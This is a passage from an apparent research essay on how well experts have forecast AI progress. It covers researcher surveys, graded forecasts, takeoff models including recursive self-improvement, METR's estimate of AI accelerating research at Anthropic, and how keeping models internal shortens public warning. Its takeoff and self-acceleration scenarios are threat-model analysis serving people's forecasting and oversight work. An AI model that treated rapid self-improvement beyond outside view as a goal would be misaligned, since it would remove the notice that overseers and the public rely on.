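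The hardest objection to answer is that smooth progress can have sudden effects once it passes a threshold, as it did with planes. Many people cite nuclear chain reactions as an example. Grace (2015) notes in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* that this analogy is about how quickly a pile of nuclear material goes from nearly inert to highly reactive, not about the jump in explosive power. The equivalent in AI would be a system good enough to improve its successors, which then improve theirs. AI Impacts replies that feedback loops are common and very rarely grow fast enough to dominate everything else, so anyone who expects this one to dominate needs a further reason. Automating AI research could be such a reason if AI came to do most of the work.

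The point at which machines overtake people might be a threshold too. AI Impacts doubts this because people differ in skill and machines overtake them at different times on different tasks. People can also use a machine for the part it does well, as drivers did with satellite navigation long before any car could drive itself. This makes the change more gradual, but not every skill can be used separately. A driver can't use a computer's faster reactions if the computer can't steer safely, so that benefit arrives only when the computer can do the whole job.

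## How well have experts foreseen AI progress?

Counting past jumps in technology gives only a rough idea of how much notice people will have of human-level AI. Governments and charities could instead rely on experts to predict it, but this makes sense only if experts have a good record. Most experts have expected advances in what AI can do to come later than they did, sometimes by months and sometimes by decades. Some of the best-known forecasts about jobs made the opposite mistake and expected change too soon.

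### Four surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, asking almost identical questions each time. It contacted people who had recently published at leading AI venues. In 2016, 21% of the 1,634 people contacted replied, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). In 2023, about 15% of roughly 20,000 replied. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the organisers paid respondents and kept the invitation vague to avoid attracting mainly people with strong opinions about AI's dangers.

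| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI by | 50% chance of full automation by | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

AI Impacts first reported the 2022 date for HLMI as 2059, and later changes to its code and data cleaning moved it to 2060.

Each of these dates is the year in which the average of the respondents' forecasts reached 50%, which is not the same as a typical respondent's answer. Each person gave three pairs of a year and a probability, and the researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and then averaged the curves. A large sceptical minority can therefore delay the date a lot. If 45% of respondents thought full automation would take many centuries, the other 55% would have to be about 91% sure that it would happen by a given year before the average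 for that year reached 50%. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the curve-fitting and the averaging involve judgment calls.

The HLMI date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. But Grace and colleagues found that the dates for the 32 specific tasks in both of the later surveys moved by only one year on average. This suggests that few researchers had worked out their HLMI forecasts from their task forecasts, or the reverse.

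### Why similar questions gave dates decades apart

The gap between HLMI and full automation exceeded 60 years in all three surveys, so it wasn't unique to 2023. It may be partly because respondents thought about particular jobs first, or about physical work. Also, only the HLMI question told them to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so anyone who expected a war or a collapse had a reason to give full automation a later date. This difference in instructions seems unlikely to account for a gap of 69 years.

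An experiment within the survey shows more clearly how much wording matters. The researchers asked a random half of the respondents to name the years by which HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. They asked the other half how likely it was within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The 50% point was 17 years away, in 2040, for people who named years and 34 years away, in 2057, for people who gave probabilities. Perhaps a list that runs to 50 years makes distant dates seem normal, but nobody knows which version is more accurate. The published date of 2047 comes from weighting the two versions equally.

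Changing the question's wording moved the forecast date by more than an exceptionally eventful year in AI did. The shift towards earlier dates was still real, since even the 34-year answer was sooner than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years. Comparing answers to the same question over time is safer than relying on any one date.

### Forecasts that have come due

HLMI doesn't exist yet, so nobody can check those dates, but many shorter-term forecasts can now be checked. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, held a forecasting tournament for 169 people. Some were specialists in subjects such as AI, and others were "superforecasters", people with outstanding records at predicting mostly geopolitical events. One question was when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age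 mathematicians. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and specialists 8.6%, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Averaged over the Olympiad and three other AI tests, superforecasters gave the actual results a 9.7% chance and specialists 24.6%. Better language models caused all four surprises, so together they are weaker evidence than four independent surprises in the same direction would be.

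Two researchers had also bet on the Olympiad. Paul Christiano expected AI to improve fairly smoothly, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, thought sudden leaps more likely. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano recorded an 8% chance of a gold medal by 2025, against at least 16% for Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky's forecast was closer to the outcome, but one result can't settle whether AI tends to improve smoothly or in leaps.

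Superforecasters also did worst in an experiment by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, who collected forecasts of AI test scores between 2021 and 2023. Sarma and colleagues report that machine-learning researchers' forecasts had improved by the second year, while superforecasters still expected progress to be slower than it was.

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its median expert predicted that AI would score 33% on a test of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of those problems soon after the survey closed. In spring 2026 the panel forecast the length of the longest software task that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured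 by how long the task takes a human expert. The median expert said 3.4 hours. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* says that METR, an independent group that tests AI systems, published a result of 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

People who already expected rapid progress did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores forecasts from 421 people, half of whom expected HLMI by 2030. They were recruited mainly through a newsletter and social media. Their median forecasts were almost exactly right on two of five AI tests. But they expected three AI developers' combined revenue to reach $16 billion a year, and it reached $30.4 billion. They also overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's biggest problem.

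In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who had argued in March 2025 that human-level AI could well arrive by 2030, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. He judged that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts somewhat less. He judged that only the heads of AI companies had been mostly too optimistic. Developments they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

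| Question | Forecasters | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, end of 2025 | Epoch AI's 421 | 40% | 40.7% |
| Score on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing software, end of 2025 | Epoch AI's 421 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Score on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, end of 2025 | Epoch AI's 421 | 62% | 82% |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem, end of 2025 | Epoch AI's 421 | 2% | About 0.6% |
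| AI scores 33% on hard programming problems | Panel experts | End of 2030 | About five years early |
| Length of software task at 80% success, end of 2026 | Panel experts | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |

Company leaders look much worse in *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) by AI Forecast Ledger, an anonymous website that tracks prominent predictions. Of the five predictions it had settled by September 2026, four had failed, including one by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that AI would write 90% of code by 2025. However, the ledger counts a late success as a failure, whereas Todd considered how late it was, and five prominent predictions are a poor sample. For someone planning a four-year project, a forecast that comes true a year late is still more useful than one that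 comes true five years early.

### Mathematics in 2026

Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In 2023, AI researchers' combined forecast was that AI would need 22 years to prove theorems worthy of top journals, and 27 years to solve a long-standing problem such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a million-dollar reward. When AI Impacts asked over 1,000 researchers again in December 2024, the median date for solving such a problem was about 2054, according to Todd.

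Expertise in mathematics evidently didn't help much in forecasting what AI would do in the field. In September 2026 AI apparently solved a Millennium Prize Problem about the equations that describe fluid flow, though Todd notes that formally validating the solution could take several years. If the solution holds, it came 28 years earlier than predicted by a forecast less than two years old. By October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. In November Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced that about six weeks' work with the company's model Claude had produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026) reports that a month earlier Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had guessed that people and AI would together prove it around 2050.

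Hardly anyone else did much better. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or help to, by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave at least 81% and another quarter gave 30% or less, according to Wladawsky-Berger. Todd, who was more optimistic than most of the panel about AI's test scores, gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict the breakthroughs. The AI critic Gary Marcus called that forecast "pure fantasy". Schmidt deserves credit, but so many people were making predictions that at least one was likely to be right.

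There had been signs that the result on flowing fluids was coming. The best score on FrontierMath rose from 2% in late 2024 to about 40% a year later and 94% by September 2026. Forecasters had predicted the 2025 score almost perfectly. Todd had doubted that the faster progress since 2024 would last, and had expected a wider gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. Anyone who had treated the Olympiad result as a warning would have had 14 months' notice, which is enough time to change a hiring plan but much less than it takes to finish a doctorate.

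The change has already affected early-career mathematicians. In *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions. About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Almost all respondents answered before 6 October, when OpenAI released hundreds of results at once, and all answered before the Riemann proof. Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) adds that 76.3% expected getting an academic post to become harder. DeepTech reports that more than half of those who used AI in their research disliked doing so, but about 17% of all respondents paid $200 a month for the top version of ChatGPT, largely because they feared falling behind.

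The survey began as a questionnaire within one department and then spread, so worried people may have been more likely to answer. Some who said they intended to leave may also stay. Even so, the answers show that people were reconsidering their careers well before any change could appear in employment statistics. The 2023 survey of AI researchers seems odd by comparison, because when Grace and colleagues asked which occupations machines would take over last, the most common answer was computing and mathematical jobs.

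### Predictions about jobs that came too early

In *The Future of Employment* (2013), the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation. They and other researchers first judged whether machines could take over each of 70 occupations. Frey and Osborne then trained a statistical model on those judgments, using data on how much dexterity, creativity and social skill each job needs, and applied it to 702 occupations. The 47% is the share of workers in occupations that the model rated at least 70% likely to be automatable, perhaps within a decade or two.

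Thirteen years later, Todd finds no large effect of AI on employment. Frey and Osborne had estimated what machines might become able to do, and did not try to predict how many jobs would disappear. The second decade of their estimate also runs until 2033. But many readers took the figure as a forecast of job losses, and such a forecast was far too early. The estimate also depended heavily on the first 70 judgments. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) describes a survey in which specialists and lay people classified the same occupations. The specialists thought fewer of them were at risk.

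*Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) has a similar problem. It surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. The median respondent thought machines could already do 21.5% of the tasks people were paid for, and expected 40% by 2023 and 60% by 2028. There is no agreed test for whether a task is automatable, so nobody can say whether the 40% forecast was right. Actual use is easier to measure. Todd reports that AI assisted with 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, more than the 4% most forecasters had expected.

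In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, whose work underlies much of modern AI, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than they could within five years, or perhaps ten. AI Forecast Ledger marks this as a miss. *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (Mousa, 2025) reports that American programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology training places in 2025. Even with good software, Hinton's advice would have been sound only if hospitals bought it, regulators and insurers accepted its use without a doctor, and faster readings left the demand for scans unchanged. Radiologists also do other work, such as advising colleagues and talking to patients. An expert on AI has no special knowledge of most of these things.

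### What forecasters expect now

Several forecasters brought their dates forward in November 2026. Earlier that year, Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, had estimated that superintelligence was most of a decade away or more. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was the speed of progress in mathematics. AI may progress more easily in mathematics than in other fields, though, because a computer can check a proof but can't check a business strategy or a medical policy in the same way.

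Evidence from inside Anthropic led the AI Futures Project to bring its forecast forward. METR had estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and that roughly 80% of the speed-up came from AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded by forecasting that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. They mean AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers if it could have only one of the two. In August, the most optimistic of them had given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. METR's estimate covers only one developer and is uncertain. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old rate.

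Even so, forecasters had recently thought a tripling in the pace of AI progress unlikely. In METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), a pilot survey, eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two. The median was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). That pace is now at the top of METR's range for Anthropic.

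Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, expects a longer wait. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gave about a 20% chance that a feedback loop in AI research would be fast enough to produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. Epoch AI traces much of the disagreement between Erdil and Lifland to how well test scores measure progress towards human-level AI. Erdil could therefore accept every result in the table above and still expect most work to take much longer to automate.

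The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave later dates in spring 2026, before the mathematics results. It defined artificial general intelligence as AI that beats strong professionals at nearly all desk work, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert thought there was an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree it existed before 2100. Assuming that happens, the median forecast date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. With the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century included, the experts' forecast would reach 50% in roughly the late 2050s.

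### How far to trust each kind of forecaster

Forecasts that extend a measured trend by about a year deserve the most trust. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple algorithm that continued the current trend, though the group's median forecast was much more accurate than a typical member's. The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Specialists expected machines to capture 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Experts don't underestimate every technology, so they may not always underestimate AI.

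Superforecasters matched specialists overall on the 38 tournament questions that had come due, but were clearly worse on AI. Assuming that most things change slowly works well in geopolitics, but it made their AI forecasts worse. They may have learned from this, since in spring 2026 they expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert did. Surveys of AI researchers are good evidence that opinion is changing and that specialists disagree. They are much weaker evidence of timing, so a government shouldn't rely on a survey date of 2047 to give it two decades to prepare.

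Company leaders can see systems that outsiders can't, but they also use their forecasts to raise money. Todd's rule of allowing up to three times as long as they predict fits a period when progress was speeding up, and might fail if progress slowed. Company leaders' and AI researchers' predictions about jobs call for more skepticism, because employers and regulators affect jobs as much as the technology does. Economists know more about those influences, but most of the forecasts they gave in a 2026 survey can't be checked yet because they are for future dates.

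Nobody has earned much trust in forecasting dates decades away. In the tournament, participants' accuracy on short-term questions was almost unrelated to their views on long-term risks. Among Epoch AI's 421 forecasters, those who expected HLMI by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later. We therefore can't tell from the record whether Lifland or Erdil is right. The record does suggest that the public will get less notice of new capabilities than it would if experts were reliable, because most people depend on experts for warning. Even a slightly lower chance of public notice would change the decision of the charity with two projects.

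## Which paths to human-level AI are plausible, and how much time does each leave?

Experts disagree too much about when human-level AI might arrive for anyone to plan around a single year. People can still work out the different ways it might arrive, what each would look like from outside, and how much time each would leave to react.

In the mid-2010s, people discussing paths to human-level AI mostly meant technologies. Brain emulation would mean scanning a human brain in fine detail and simulating its neurons on a computer. Brain-inspired AI would use some of the brain's working principles without copying any particular brain. Other kinds of machine learning would train programs on data, using whatever design worked best.

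The paths seemed likely to give different amounts of notice because their warning signs would differ. Emulation needs better scanners, accurate models of neurons and a lot of computing power, all of which outsiders could track. Researchers would presumably also emulate a worm and a mouse before a person. That could give decades of notice of the capability, but an incomplete emulation of a human brain would be of little use to employers, so the economic effects might begin suddenly. Brain-inspired AI might depend on a single insight about how the brain learns, which a small team could find without warning and keep secret. Machine learning seemed more likely to improve gradually, with test scores and products that anyone could follow, although nobody knew how much computing power it would need to reach human level.

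Machine learning has so far advanced much further than brain emulation. Today's leading systems are neural networks, which are loosely inspired by the brain, but most of their progress has come from more computing power, more data and better training methods. In emulation, researchers published the first complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain in 2024. It has about 140,000 neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a human brain.

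The main disagreement now is about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, or from a small economic role to a dominant one.

### What counts as a slow takeoff?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it lasted decades or centuries, moderate if it lasted months or years, and fast if it lasted minutes to days. As AI Impacts notes, it is often unclear what would count as a takeoff having happened. Paul Christiano proposed a test that people could check against economic data. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period that ends before the first one-year period in which it doubles. The growth rates follow from the doubling times:

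growth per year = 2^(1 / years to double) − 1

Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. The world economy has recently grown at about 3%, so even Christiano's slow takeoff, which Bostrom would have called moderate, would be an extraordinary boom.

History mostly fits the slow pattern. AI Impacts looked for times when world output doubled over some period without having first doubled over a period four times as long. It found only two likely cases, one between 4000 and 3000 BC and the other between 10,000 and 4000 BC. But estimates of output that long ago are very rough, and the world economy has doubled too few times to provide many tests.

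In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano argues that before anyone builds incredibly powerful AI, someone will build slightly worse AI and people will put it to use. AI that could raise growth to 50% a year should come before AI that could raise it to 100%, probably by years. Christiano expected weaker systems to transform the world first, so the dispute is mostly about what happens before incredibly powerful AI arrives.

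Eliezer Yudkowsky expected much less economic change first, guessing in a 2021 exchange with Christiano that growth would stay at around 5% until AI abruptly ended the world. One reason was that things other than technology often hold the economy back. Scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, and approval took up most of the remaining time, so designing it in an hour would hardly help. AI might be good enough to drive a car long before it was good enough for regulators to approve it.

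Yudkowsky's other reason came from evolution. Chimpanzees have most of the machinery of a human brain but far less than a tenth of humanity's effect on the world, so an AI with nearly all the necessary ingredients might have little impact until it gained the last one. Christiano replied that evolution wasn't selecting apes for usefulness, whereas developers are trying to make AI useful, so its usefulness should rise more smoothly. AI Impacts' historical cases give this some support, because measures close to a product's main purpose rarely jumped. Yudkowsky answered that the human brain still shows that a small design change can produce much wider abilities.

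So far, companies have sold weaker AI widely, as Christiano expected, but world output has stayed close to its old trend, as Yudkowsky expected.

Smooth progress could also fail Christiano's test. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* shows how by dividing the economy into a part that AI drives and everything else. Suppose the AI part is 1% of the economy and grows tenfold each year, while the rest grows at 3%. Total growth would be about 12% in the first year, 83% in the second and 440% in the third. The first one-year doubling would begin early in the second year, before any four-year doubling had finished. Someone who watched only GDP would see a sudden takeoff, even though the AI part had grown at a steady rate throughout.

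### Four paths from here

The table compares four paths that still look plausible. The window is the time between the first clear sign visible to outsiders and the largest effects. Each length is a rough judgment.

| Path | Order of events | What outsiders would see first | Likely window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady improvement with slow uptake | AI improves, firms adopt it gradually, jobs and productivity change | High test scores but little change in most firms | Ten years or more |
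| Fast but continuous takeoff | AI can do a fifth of cognitive tasks, investment surges, AI can do the rest | Steep growth in AI revenue and investment | Two to five years |
| Self-acceleration | AI automates AI research, AI improves very quickly, the wider world changes | Bigger improvements between models, if developers release them | A few months to about 18 months |
| Stall after heavy investment | Spending outruns results, investors pull back, progress resumes later | Slower revenue growth and cancelled data centres | Perhaps five years or more, but progress could restart suddenly |

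### Steady improvement with slow uptake

AI might keep improving while firms take a long time to use it well, which is roughly the view called "AI as normal technology". There are signs of this even in software, where AI is strongest. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) links to a news report of a study in which AI agents wrote more code but companies didn't finish more software, because people still had to review all the code.

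Current AI also lacks some skills that workers need. Dwarkesh Patel has long argued that today's models can't learn on the job as people do. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he rejects the idea that a system like OpenAI's GPT-6 could already automate all white-collar work. A model that scores well on a test may still be a poor replacement for an employee who has spent three years learning how an office works.

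On this path, governments could watch AI spread from one industry to another and adjust taxes, benefits and training in response. A decade or more would be enough time for the charity's slow project, training officials, to produce results. But governments would have that long to prepare only for the effects on jobs, not for dangerous capabilities, and even that time could be cut short. If AI could review code reliably, for example, the bottleneck in the software study would disappear.

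### A fast but continuous takeoff

Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate the length of a takeoff in a 2023 model. The model is "compute-centric" because it assumes that AI's abilities depend mainly on how much effective computing goes into training:

effective computing = spending × computing per dollar × software efficiency

Better algorithms count as extra computing because they get the same result with fewer chips. The model needs an estimate of how much effective computing it would take to train AI that could do all cognitive tasks, and how much less would be enough to train AI that could do 20% of them, weighted by economic value. It also needs estimates of how fast spending, chips and software would improve, and how much research each improvement takes.

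Davidson's central guess was that going from 20% to 100% would take about 10,000 times as much effective computing. If effective computing grew tenfold each year, the takeoff would last four years. A feedback loop shortens this:

1. AI that can do a fifth of cognitive tasks is worth a lot of money, so investors spend more on training.
2. AI also does some of the research on chips and software, which makes both improve faster.
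3. The extra effective computing produces AI that can do more tasks, and the loop repeats.

With the feedback loop included, Davidson estimated about three years to get from 20% to 100%, and less than another year to reach AI well beyond human ability. The result depends heavily on the size of the gap. If the gap were a factor of 100, tenfold annual growth would close it in two years even without feedback. Davidson also assumes that abilities rise fairly smoothly with computing, which Yudkowsky disputes with his chimpanzee argument.

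Three years would be enough for a government to pass emergency legislation, but probably not to rebuild a tax system. People might not have the full three years, because there is no agreed test for when AI passes 20%, and outsiders would have to infer it from financial figures. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and was growing at a rate of 8 times a year in early 2026. Part of this acceleration came from Anthropic, which had been growing about tenfold a year, becoming a larger share of the total, while OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold. The figures are therefore weaker evidence of a takeoff than they appear. By November, Patel was asking guests why revenue growth was slowing.

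### Self-acceleration through AI research

A takeoff could be much shorter if AI first transformed AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines "recursive self-improvement" as an AI system designing and developing its own successor without human help. Anthropic says it has not yet reached that point and that recursive self-improvement is not inevitable.

The fastest path requires only better software. A company uses AI to find ways of getting better AI out of the chips it already has, and the better AI then finds the next improvements sooner. Nobody has to build a factory or persuade a customer, so this loop could run faster than the rest of the economy can change. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, described the result as something like ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thinks this is unlikely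 within three years, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put the chance above 50%.

They disagree partly about diminishing returns. Improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and testing ideas takes computing power as well as thought. The loop speeds up only if AI gets better at research faster than the research gets harder.

*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario by Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues (2025), shows how this could produce a window of about a year. In the scenario, AI fully automates coding early in 2027, surpasses the best human AI researchers, and reaches superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything, by the end of the year. The forecasters estimated these dates by taking the time people would need to reach each milestone without AI's help and dividing it by how much AI would speed up the work. For example, if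 people would need ten years to get from one milestone to the next, and AI made research 20 times as fast, that step would take six months. In the scenario, the speed-up grows with each milestone, so even hard steps take little time.

The window is shorter than Davidson's mainly because it starts later, when AI can already do all the coding at a leading laboratory. Davidson's starts when AI can do a fifth of cognitive tasks across the economy.

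The forecasters have revised their views several times:

- In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. At that pace, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They expected it to be slower still, before counting any help from AI, because computing and staff would grow more slowly.
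- By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put the pace at 70–90% of the scenario's. Three forecasters gave median dates of November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030 for AI that could take over coding. They also allowed for the time it takes to train a new model before software improvements take effect, which made a very fast takeoff less likely.
- In November, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI was already speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7, which was five months *ahead* of the scenario. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028, if nobody deliberately slowed down.

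In August, even the most aggressive forecaster's model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. The forecasts changed mainly because of a report on one company. Forecasters who change their minds this much in three months may well do so again.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, estimates that Anthropic's recent progress on well-specified tasks was roughly twice as fast as its progress between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), an account on a small news site, summarises METR's method. A team equal to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data.

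The main public evidence of acceleration is an internal index that combines Anthropic models' scores on many tests into one scale. The index rose 1.9 times as fast from October 2025 as it had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. This may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to tests than its rivals'. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for most of it. But AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training.

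Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying its release could help other developers go faster. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment on the central question. METR took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models, but it depends on companies for access. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, which METR disclosed, and METR had a colleague check that person's work.

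A doubling of overall progress would require a much larger speed-up of the researchers themselves. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explained why. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. The argument has three steps:

1. Overall progress comes from software and from training computing. If computing hasn't sped up, software must be improving more than twice as fast, at perhaps 2 to 3 times its old rate.
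2. Software progress comes from researchers' work and from experiments, which need chips. If the two matter equally, researchers' output must have risen by the square of that rate, or 4 to 9 times.
3. After months of faster progress, the easy improvements have gone, so keeping up the pace takes even more. That brings the estimate to about 10 times.

Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about 12 times. That agreement isn't very reassuring, since METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for problems including its small sample, and warned that people find it hard to judge such effects accurately. The second step also depends on the assumption that researchers' work accounts for half of software progress. If it accounted for 70%, software improving 2.5 times as fast would require 3.7 times the output rather than 6.3. Anyone who finds a tenfold speed-up hard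 to believe also has a reason to doubt that AI explains most of the doubling.

Anthropic reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code as they did between 2021 and 2025. Kwa (2026), another METR researcher, estimated that this would make researchers at least twice as productive if the code is as good as before. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". The company meets it if it observes *or expects* progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and the automation of AI research is a plausible cause. According to Cotra, Anthropic said in early November, in the filing for its stock-market listing, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thought METR's findings showed that it already had. Anthropic then amended the filing to say it had met the threshold, based on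 the progress it expected rather than what it had observed from current models. The announcement is therefore partly a company's forecast and doesn't independently confirm METR's estimate.

Cotra noted that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Christiano, who recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking in a personal capacity, gave this about a one in three chance if developers don't slow down (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Such an early arrival would be hard to reconcile with his own definition of a slow takeoff, in which world output finishes doubling over four years before it starts to double in one. Even a four-year doubling that began in December 2026 would not finish until the end of 2030, so superintelligence that arrived in late 2027 would have to exist for about three years before a one-year doubling could start.

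The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) was less convinced in *Quickly, There's No Time*, putting the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and warning against plans that would fail if one took longer to arrive. METR's index covers tasks with clear answers, and AI may be much slower to master judgments such as which research project is worth a year's computing budget. Even so, METR's evidence makes a short window much more plausible than it was a year ago.

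### A stall after heavy investment

Progress could also slow after companies have spent heavily. Further increases in the size of training runs might bring smaller gains, and investors might lose patience before product revenue covered the cost of the chips. Developers would then train fewer large models, and progress would depend on cheaper improvements until investment recovered.

AI progress may slow when developers can no longer rapidly increase the share of computing they use for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards its successes. *METR Time Horizons*, an outside commentary on METR's data, calculated that the length of software tasks AI could handle was growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It expected the slower pace to return in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing.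 Raising that share from 1% to 50% multiplies the computing for reinforcement learning by 50, but a developer can only do this once. After that, computing for reinforcement learning can't grow much faster than the total computing budget.

There was little sign of this by late 2026. METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). Investment can still fall for other reasons, such as a financial crisis or a war that disrupts chip supplies.

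The first public signs of a stall would probably be slower revenue growth, cancelled data centres and test scores that stopped rising. Each can also occur without a stall. For example, price competition can slow revenue growth, and scores level off when models get nearly everything right, as they increasingly do on the tests Anthropic uses. Firms would keep adopting existing AI even if research stalled, so a stall would not protect bookkeepers' jobs.

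A stall might give governments and charities five years or more to prepare, but they could easily waste that time because many people would conclude that the earlier warnings had been wrong. The chips and trained researchers would still be there, so one better algorithm could restart progress quickly, and society might then have less time to prepare than it did the first time.

### How secrecy shortens the window

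These windows all assume that outsiders can see the first signs. That is reasonable when AI spreads through ordinary firms, but much less so when a company uses AI to improve its own AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. The faster trend became clear only with the scores of models that Anthropic had kept for internal use.

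A fixed delay between internal use and release also leaves the public further behind as progress speeds up. Suppose a company always keeps its best model to itself for three months. If progress becomes twice as fast, that delay covers what used to be six months of progress, and if it becomes ten times as fast, two and a half years. The same policy that once reduced the public's notice only slightly could eventually take away most of it.

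How much notice society gets also depends on what companies choose to publish. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 acknowledged a large speed-up from AI but put it at less than double. The private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and acknowledged that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. The public statement may have been accurate, but it gave readers a poor idea of how close the company was to its own threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from that July's models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

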